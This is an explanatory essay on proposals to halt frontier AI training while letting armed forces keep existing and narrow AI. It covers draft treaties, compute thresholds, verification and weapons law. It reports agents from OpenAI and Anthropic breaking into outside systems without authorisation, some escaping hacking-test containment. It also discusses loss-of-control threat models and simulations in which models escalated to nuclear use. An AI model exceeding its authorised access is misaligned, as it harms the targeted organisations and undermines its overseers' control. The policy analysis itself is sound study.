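# Halting frontier AI training while letting armed forces use existing and narrow AI

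## What a halt would stop and what armed forces could keep

A halt on frontier AI training is a proposed national or international rule that would forbid training AI systems more capable than any that exist. Its advocates fear that systems far more capable than people could escape human control, and they want development to stop before anyone builds one. No government has adopted such a rule, but researchers and legislators have drafted versions that differ on what they would still allow.

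A halt on frontier AI training is hard to apply to armed forces. Defence ministries already use commercial models on classified material. In September 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that his department had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload away from a single supplier, Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Defence ministries also want AI for targeting, logistics and intelligence. Few generals would support a halt that took away all these uses, but exempting armed forces would let the developers whom outsiders can least observe continue frontier training.

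One design tries to avoid both outcomes. It bans frontier training for everyone but lets armed forces keep running existing models (those whose training ended before the halt took effect) and keep training narrow systems. A narrow system is an AI built for one task or domain that can do little outside it, although people disagree about the definition. Here, "the military permission" means what this design lets armed forces do.

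### How developers make a model and how people run it

A large language model is a general-purpose model, meaning it can do many unrelated tasks. It consists of a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, which nobody sets by hand.

Pre-training sets the values of a model's parameters. The developer starts with random numbers, has the model predict each next fragment of text, and after every batch shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Repeating this over trillions of fragments occupies thousands of specialised chips, wired together, for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

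Post-training is further training of the model that pre-training produced. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the behaviour wanted, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods change the model's parameters, usually with far less computation than pre-training, although developers of recent models have used a lot of computation for reinforcement learning.

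Inference means running a trained model to answer questions, which does not change the model file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can do this, so an army that keeps a copy on its own servers can use it for years without help from the company that trained it.

A rule can stop training and let use continue because the two are separate computations. A ban on frontier training forbids future training runs and leaves existing models intact. Training and use also look different from outside. A large training run ties up thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, while running a trained model (inference) breaks up into many small, independent requests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the best-known draft of a halt, builds on that difference. It comes from the Machine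 Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under the draft, inspectors first establish whether a set of chips is running existing models or training new ones.

Scher and colleagues' case for halting training but not use depends on the models that exist on the day of the halt being tolerable to use. If somebody has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or that could automate much of AI research, then the rules must cover inference too, which they concede would be more invasive. The condition looked more likely to hold in 2025 than it does now. Just before Thanksgiving 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost from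 Axios, summarises the report. Staff beliefs are weak evidence about what the models can do, but they are a reason to doubt that the models existing at the time of a halt would be safe to keep using.

### Why drafters count arithmetic

Drafters measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (elementary additions and multiplications) that the chips perform. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, for some years the standard AI chip, performs at best roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so one chip would need about 127 years for that run. Two thousand chips would need a little over three weeks at full speed, though real runs are slower.

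A training threshold is the amount of computation, in FLOP, above which a halt bans a training run or requires monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

The drafters are worried about what a model can do, but they use the amount of arithmetic in its training as a stand-in because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before the run. Developers discover those capabilities by testing the model, and by then it is a file that people can copy, steal or refuse to delete. The arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), can be estimated in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration. Inspectors can also try to find and count the chips, since a run of this size takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones.

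A limit on training computation becomes a less reliable limit on capability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a three-year halt, a training run at the threshold would end up matching one that used 27 times as much computation at the start. Progress also comes in jumps, and they cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. They would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well as training, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also set the training threshold low, below the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI gives away.

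Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants legal limits but would draw them differently. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave an expert agency to set them. A capability threshold comes closer to the actual worry, but to apply one the agency has to test the model, perhaps several times during training, and so needs access to it. An agency can reasonably demand that access from a company, but a rival state may never get more than a count of chips from a defence ministry's classified data centre.

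### Four ways to draw the scope

The strictest kind of halt restricts use as well as training. A bill in the US Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, comes closest to this. They propose that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligence, and their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

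The bill's effect on current AI use depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed" and refers to most domains. Under the summary's wider wording, an existing model might qualify, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. The sponsors mention no military exemption in either document. They also don't specify there whether an "entity" includes a federal department such as Defense, which would determine whether the bill applies to armed forces.

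A looser design, such as the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted, halts frontier training for everyone but leaves use unrestricted. They define the forbidden runs by size, whoever carries them out, and count covert projects backed by member states among the main threats to the scheme. Existing models stay in service. They also exempt "safe, application-specific" AI, such as self-driving cars. It is doubtful that an army could claim this exemption for a targeting model, since they describe the exempt uses as ones that benefit society.

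A clause explicitly permitting armed forces to train their own narrow systems would remove the doubt and leave the ban on frontier training unchanged. No such clause is in force anywhere, because no halt has taken effect.

The most permissive halt would bind only civilian developers. The European Union's AI Act does not halt AI development, but it has a similar exemption. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European company that refuses a military use therefore has only its contract to rely on. A halt with the same exemption would stop commercial laboratories from training frontier models but leave a defence ministry free to train one in secret. It would do very little for anyone worried about loss of control.

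| Scope of the halt | Frontier training by armed forces | Their use of existing models | Their training of new narrow systems | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and use both restricted | Banned | Restricted | Subject to the regulator's rules | Bill by Sanders and Casar, if "entity" covers the military |
| Training halted for everyone, use free | Banned | Free | Allowed only under exceptions open to all | Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues |
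| Training halted for everyone, with a military permission | Banned | Free | Allowed as of right | None in force |
| Civilian developers only | Free | Free | Free | None; the EU AI Act's military exclusion is a parallel |

The serious argument about armed forces is over the designs in the two middle rows. Both would stop armies from building their own frontier models but let them keep the systems they already run. They differ on whether armies could start new training runs under a rule written for armed forces.

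### Where the politics stand in December 2026

Calls to slow down now come from inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models. The leading laboratories then signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

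On 30 November Amodei went further, asking Congress for a power to block training runs and releases and for a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups cannot.

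None of these proposals is a halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal with Beijing. Some laboratory staff want to stop training new models altogether, according to Axios.

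The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one of these measures that would impose a pause by law. When its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass, with Republicans in control of Congress. Democrats have since won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. The Business Times judges that lawmakers are now more likely to pass some safety legislation, but it does not predict that they will pass a pause.

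The United States and China are discussing AI but have not agreed to limit training. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

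They did reach one understanding about armed forces. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is nearly the reverse of the halts in the two middle rows of the table, because it restrains how armies use AI but leaves them free to train whatever they like. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding, which may be why they could agree.

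### Where the views part

Supporters of a halt that exempts existing models and narrow systems argue that armed forces would give up only capabilities they do not yet have. Some critics think the exemption allows far too much, because a state could train a general model under a narrow label, or keep improving an old model until the ban on new ones meant little. Others think it allows too little, because a government that expects the next generation of models to decide wars will not settle for the present one, especially if it has to rely on a rival's promise to do the same.

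People who hold these positions disagree about several facts. They disagree about whether an inspector could tell a system built for targeting from a general-purpose model being used for targeting. They also disagree about how far post-training and heavier inference can improve an existing model without a training run that crosses the threshold, and so about how many years the limit would be effective. Secrecy makes compliance harder to verify, because every method for checking chips assumes some access to them and armed forces guard their data centres more closely than anyone else. Another dispute is over how much military advantage today's models and narrow systems already provide, which determines how much an army would really be giving up. Both sides appeal to the history of arms control, but they draw different lessons from the cases in which armed forces accepted limits on weapons they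 wanted.

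## The case for halting new training and keeping present uses

Supporters of halting only training believe the greatest danger comes from systems nobody has built yet. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in their draft as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers cannot reliably control what such a system would pursue, and that nobody could undo a mistake made with one. They also list harms from AI that stays under human control, including wars that begin because AI has undermined nuclear deterrence, but they think humanity would probably survive those. By this reasoning, an army may keep the models it has, because it could do terrible things with them but could not accidentally cause human extinction.

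The draft sets such a low limit on new training because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce a dangerous system. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk given three months before the draft appeared, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver has to brake early because they cannot see the edge.

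Waiting would also make the rules stricter, because a halt that came after someone had built a dangerous model would have to cover every copy of it, including those on military servers. Anyone who wants armies to keep their present tools therefore has a reason to want the halt soon.

### Why training is easier to police

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than they can determine how an existing one is used. In a large training run, groups of chips (64 chips per group in their example) work on different data and exchange the parameter updates they have computed after every step. If inspectors restrict the data connections between groups, these exchanges become so slow that the run is impractical, while inference could continue almost as before.

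Checking how a model is used is harder than checking training, because an inspector would need to know what people were asking the model to do. For an army, that could mean showing a rival its intelligence questions and plans. A check on training only has to establish what kind of computation the chips are performing.

Scher called research on connection limits early-stage and asked whether the limits would still work if developers got better at training across poorly connected chips. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was still working on the question in July 2026, when it published a project on connection limits.

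### Why states might sign

Scher said in his talk that an ideal treaty prevents the danger, lets each side check the other and requires signatories to give up little. Allowing present uses limits what they give up, because companies can go on selling the models they have and armies can go on using theirs. A government that signs does give up future systems, but it loses nothing of value if Scher is right that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its owner too. He contrasts this with a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage over rivals. Abecassis, another of the draft's four authors, compares the signatories to former enemies who form a defensive military alliance against a common threat.

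That argument persuades only governments that already share the fear. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt AI development. They also accept that the United States would lose its lead, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that inspections might leak secrets. Scher contrasted AI with the CFC gases that governments banned under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. The market for those gases was worth about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. A market's size and a company's share value are different measures, but AI clearly has far more money behind it.

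MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. In a separate post about countries that stay outside, MIRI proposes giving members access to shared computing for beneficial uses, while cutting off outsiders' supply of AI chips and restricting trade with them. Members might also sabotage outsiders' banned projects. A defence ministry that doubted the danger might still join just to get chips.

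### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft has fifteen articles, each with notes. It limits individual training runs, and the limits are stricter for post-training (further training of a finished model) than for training a new model.

| Size of the run in FLOP | Training a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
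| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exception | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 10^22 partly because hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and partly because models trained at that scale had so far looked harmless. They call all their numbers guesses that need further study.

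The limit on post-training is stricter because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using these models, but they think inspectors could stop anyone from modifying them heavily. With approval, an army could still adapt an existing model to its own data, using up to 10^23 FLOP in a run. That is about 2.5% of the computation they estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

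Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it beforehand to the coalition's technical body and disclose all training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run on site and in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. The technical body could demand copies of the model during and after training, and pause the run if the model's abilities or behaviour looked worrying.

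The draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of training them outside monitored sites, and faster AI chips. It allows research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks, as long as that research does not advance general capabilities.

The technical body's director-general could also grant exceptions. Scher and colleagues give driverless vehicles, medicine and safety testing as examples, and would let the director-general add anything else he or she judges safe. An exception could make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, or permit a supervised run above 10^24. The United States and China could each veto any of the technical body's decisions, including these exceptions.

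### What armed forces would keep and lose

None of these rules exempts armed forces. Under Article IV, each state promises not to carry out banned runs itself and not to let any entity in its jurisdiction do so. A defence ministry is part of the state, so the first promise covers it. The articles on chips and research are equally general.

Armed forces could still run existing models for any purpose except developing superintelligence or doing the restricted research. They could also train any system below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. That is ample for many narrow systems, and a model that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs usually needs far less. Their researchers could work on targeting or logistics, because research on specific applications is allowed whether or not the application benefits society.

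The rules are stricter above 10^22 FLOP. A navy that wanted to train a sonar model with 10^23 FLOP, for example, would have to open its code and recordings to the technical body, get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and hand over the finished model on request. Reviewers would see the data under supervision and could not take copies, but few navies would accept even that. The navy could ask for an exception, but either Washington or Beijing could block it. In practice, armed forces probably could not train new systems much above 10^22 FLOP.

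Running existing models would also come with conditions. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared, monitored site. Article VII allows lighter checks at sites that matter to national security, with more automation and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues included this exception because armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse ordinary monitoring, but they admit that other states might find the exception unfair. If the technical body could not establish that a site was obeying the rules, the owner would have to switch off the chips there.

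A state could leave the agreement by giving twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. An army that depended on AI would then lose most of its capacity to run it. This makes leaving unattractive, as Scher and colleagues intend, but it may also make generals reluctant to join.

Cheating would carry a greater risk. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII allows other states to respond, as a last resort, with cyber operations or military strikes on the hardware, and the signatories agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A defence ministry that secretly trained a large model could therefore make its data centres a lawful target under the agreement, even if it only wanted a better planning tool.

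The only specific limits on how armed forces use AI are in the appendices. One appendix describes how governments might reach the agreement in stages. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. In the next, they would confidentially tell each other once a year what their most consequential AI systems do, what hardware those systems need and where the data centres are, but would not have to share the models' parameters. Scher and colleagues present the stages as a hypothetical path and do not recommend it. They cite a precedent for the first stage, a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that restricted AI control over nuclear weapons.

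In another appendix, on finding chips, Scher and colleagues discuss armed forces mainly as possible cheats. They expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through suppliers whose records inspectors could trace.

### Two other places to draw the line

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), would have restricted armies much more. It also set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but it would have states prohibit "civilian or military" possession and use of systems above the limit as well as their development, so an army with a copy of such a model would have to give it up. Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would stay legal, but anyone developing or using them would have to show that they were following safety rules.

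Miotti makes clear whether the treaty binds armed forces by naming them. His rule would be much harder to enforce, because someone can hide a finished model on a few disks. It would also be more burdensome now, because developers have trained many more models above 10^24 FLOP since he wrote it. Scher and colleagues made a concession by leaving existing models alone, but by 2025 nobody could have recalled the published ones anyway.

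*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) bases its argument on the kind of AI system instead of its size. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (doing many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing them well), at or above the level of the most capable people. He would stop development short of that combination and encourage what he calls tool AI, which can be very powerful as long as people keep control of it.

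Aguirre intends armed forces to be among the beneficiaries. He wants national security establishments to help make such tools secure, so that they become "a true source of defense as well as national power". He accepts that states see human-level AI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. But he argues that such a system would absorb power instead of granting it, so a state that won the race would not gain the power it sought.

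Taken alone, his criterion would allow a drone that chooses its own targets but can do nothing else, because the drone is autonomous but narrow. It would also allow a general-purpose model that plans a campaign under constant supervision. People who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds would need a separate rule.

Aguirre is stricter than Scher and colleagues about use. He proposes hard caps on the computation used both to train and to run models, because he worries about AI that operates too fast as well as AI that is too capable. Under these caps, an army could keep its existing models but might not be able to run them on the scale it wanted. The caps also make his proposal easier to apply, since inspectors can count computation more readily than they can measure autonomy or generality.

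### What has to be true

The case for halting training but allowing use depends first on existing models being too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if an army runs thousands of copies. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not "obviously seem capable enough" to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. That cautious judgement is now more than a year old, and a halt that took effect in 2027 would leave armies with the models of 2027. If those models could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to find out what each one was working on, which Scher expects to be much harder than finding training runs.

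Narrow systems would also have to stay narrow. Scher and colleagues allow work on specific applications only if it does not advance general capabilities, and they give a research division within the technical body the job of judging which projects do. That judgement may be easy for a medical model, but it is harder for a military planning system that draws on intelligence, logistics and weather, and whose owners would have strong reasons not to explain it fully.

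The compute limit would also have to fall as training methods improve. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director-general could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change would stand for thirty days before the United States and China had to agree to it. The adjustments might have to be large. The draft assumes algorithmic progress of 3× per year, but in December 2025 the same team published an analysis titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, according to MIRI's list of posts. If the higher figure is closer to the truth and some research continues despite the ban, a limit of 10^24 FLOP could become far too loose within a year or two, and armies would face repeated cuts in what they could train.

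Finally, inspectors would have to detect violations quickly, including at military sites that foreigners have never entered. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could refuse one on its own territory. The chips that run existing models can also train new ones. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s with unrestricted connections could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in little more than a day. They considered a harsher design that would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheating state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected it because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI and because they think inspectors can track the chips.

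## The case that armed forces would be allowed too much

Supporters of halting only training accept that armies will keep today's AI, because they think it cannot cause a catastrophe by accident. Humanitarian critics say that today's AI is already helping armies kill civilians, so a rule about future models would not protect the people in danger now. Other critics share the supporters' fear of losing control of AI, but they think some existing models already act in ways their operators did not authorise.

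### The harm comes from systems in use

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) sets out the basis for the humanitarian objection. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker works at Signal, which runs an encrypted messaging service. They argue that policymakers have focused on the hypothetical danger that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armies have been using AI for surveillance, intelligence and finding targets, where errors kill people.

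Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that Israel's armed forces used in Gaza. By their account, these systems used personal data to make error-prone predictions about targets and contributed to a heavy civilian death toll. They rely on an investigation by +972 Magazine, and outsiders cannot easily measure how many of the deaths would have happened without the software. None of the three is a general-purpose model. An army could probably build a similar system with far less computation than any proposed training threshold, and the military permission would let it do so without special approval.

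Khlaaf and colleagues expect general-purpose models to repeat the pattern. They cite a pitch to the Pentagon to use OpenAI's image generator to help train battlefield systems, and a contractor's advertisement for software that writes targeting reports from public sources. These sales pitches do not show that the products worked, but defence ministries have since adopted commercial models on a large scale.

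Training thresholds do not restrict these uses. Khlaaf and colleagues examined a 2023 American executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Almost no model had been trained with that much computation, so they concluded that the threshold would "effectively exempt current military use of foundation models" (their term for general-purpose models). Scher and colleagues propose a threshold a hundred times lower, but it too would not restrict existing military uses.

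Khlaaf and colleagues also doubt that computation is the right thing to limit. They think a model's military usefulness comes largely from its training data, which often includes personal information that developers scraped from the web or bought from brokers. An army can use such a model to identify and track people, and the researchers know of no reliable way to remove the information once a model is trained. They would restrict the data, and perhaps keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models.

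A halt could make that separation harder. Nobody can fully trace the data and labour behind a commercial model, so an adversary may have planted a hidden flaw in it. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want governments to assess whether armed forces could build their own general-purpose models from sources they can trace, though they warn that such models would still make mistakes and leak data. The training limits in Scher and colleagues' draft would rule out a large replacement, so armed forces might have only the commercial models that Khlaaf and colleagues consider insecure.

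Critics can also argue that a halt would make matters worse. If a treaty listed targeting among the permitted purposes, a defence ministry could cite it as approval. Laboratories that could no longer train larger models might also put more of their chips and engineers into military applications. Nobody has evidence on either effect, because no halt has been tried. The first objection applies more strongly to a treaty that explicitly permits military uses than to the draft by Scher and colleagues, which does not mention targeting.

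### Whether weapons law can fill the gap

Supporters of a halt can reply that targeting belongs in a separate treaty on weapons. The United Nations already clearly separates military from civilian AI, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The General Assembly limited its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military uses.

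The main forum for military uses of AI is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Most describe these as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. This description covers some weapons that use no AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that people using autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike.

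Many states want to ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, and to regulate all the others. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states to adopt binding rules of this kind by the end of 2026. He would also ban autonomous weapons that target people or work without human control.

States disagree about what belongs in each tier. New Zealand, Pakistan and others wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and let them attack only objects, not people (Palayer and Bruun, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such general limits because they think the lawfulness of an attack depends on its context. The United States accepts human control and judgement as useful guidance but denies that the law already requires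 them.

The talks moved forward in 2026, but less than most states wanted. According to a UN transcript, the expert group adopted its final report, with proposed elements of an agreement, by consensus on 4 September. The ICRC had judged the draft of those elements a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate one.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, 2026). The convention works by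 consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complaining that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". His institute works on limits on both frontier AI and autonomous weapons, so the two causes do not always compete for advocates. States could move the talks to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or out of the UN, but the main military powers might then stay away.

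A weapons treaty could cover changes to existing weapons that a training halt would miss. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from before the September report, would have states review any change to an existing autonomous weapon that significantly affected how it identifies, selects and engages targets. That would include a small software update that made a drone more likely to hit civilians, which no training threshold would catch.

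Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave a gap, because it would cover only weapons that attack without further human intervention. By press accounts, Lavender picked out people, and officers then ordered the strikes, which makes it a decision support system, a category that Palayer and Bruun treat separately. Diplomacy on these systems has barely begun. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI, again over the objections of the United States, Russia and Israel. Outsiders would also struggle to establish which rules applied to a strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans took part in an attack.

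So the reply meets only part of the objection. A training halt does not prevent governments from agreeing on weapons law, and it could include a clause stating that it approves no weapon or use. Without a halt, people in a war zone would face the same targeting systems and, later, more capable ones. But the treaty meant to protect them does not exist, and the versions under discussion leave out the kind of system Khlaaf and colleagues most object to. Anyone whose main concern is civilian deaths in present wars has little reason to spend effort on a halt.

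### Agents that went beyond their authority

The safety objection rests on the same concern that motivates the halt's supporters. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Some of these intrusions happened during hacking tests that were supposed to keep the agents away from real targets. Under a halt signed today, the models behind those agents would count as existing models, so an army with copies could keep running them.

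These incidents are imperfect evidence about military use. The companies had set the agents to hack and had not isolated them properly, so the test builders were partly at fault. An office assistant that summarises logistics reports has different tools and a different task. A military cyber unit, however, would deliberately give its agents hacking tools and a network connection. If one of them broke into a rival's air-defence network on its own initiative, the rival could not know that nobody had ordered it. Outsiders would also be less likely to learn of a military incident, because armed forces can classify what companies felt obliged to publish.

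The draft by Scher and colleagues limits how capable military agents can become, but not what access officers give to the agents they have.

### What crisis simulations add

Besides acting without authorisation, a model may give dangerous advice while staying within its instructions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

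On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full nuclear exchange. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and told only that model.

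At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 95% of the games. The table gives the results for each model. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
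| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, a final warning in one and a wide nuclear campaign in the other, and a simulated accident escalated it to full nuclear war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

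The models' behaviour also depended on the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may turn aggressive under time pressure, though he says he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. An army that tested a planning assistant in calm conditions could misjudge the advice the assistant would give in a crisis.

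Payne cites two earlier studies with similar findings, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

None of this shows what a model would do in a real war room. Payne's states were fictional, the game rewarded winning, and at least one scenario told a player that its opportunity might not come again. He had no human players for comparison and ran only 21 games. The models may have treated nuclear weapons as game pieces because they were playing a game. They obeyed the rules throughout, so the study provides no evidence that models exceed their authority.

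Payne observes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He presents the simulation as a way to study strategy, not as an argument for keeping models away from armies. His results bear on a more ordinary use, in which a staff officer asks a model for options and gets a list that favours force.

### Whether armies would sign anything stricter

Supporters of letting armed forces use existing and narrow AI reply to safety critics that states might never sign a halt that also restricted military use, and armies would then get the next generation of models as well. At the Geneva talks, the United States and Russia resisted binding limits even on weapons that attack without human intervention, which supports this view. Limits on use are also harder to check than limits on training.

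That answer explains why a drafter might leave military use alone, but it does not show that doing so is safe. If existing agents can break into foreign networks on their own initiative, a halt on training does not remove that danger for as long as armies run them. The halt might even preserve some faults, since the draft's cap on further training could prevent developers from correcting a model thoroughly. But more capable agents with the same faults would be more dangerous, so a critic who accepts all the evidence from 2026 could still prefer this halt to none.

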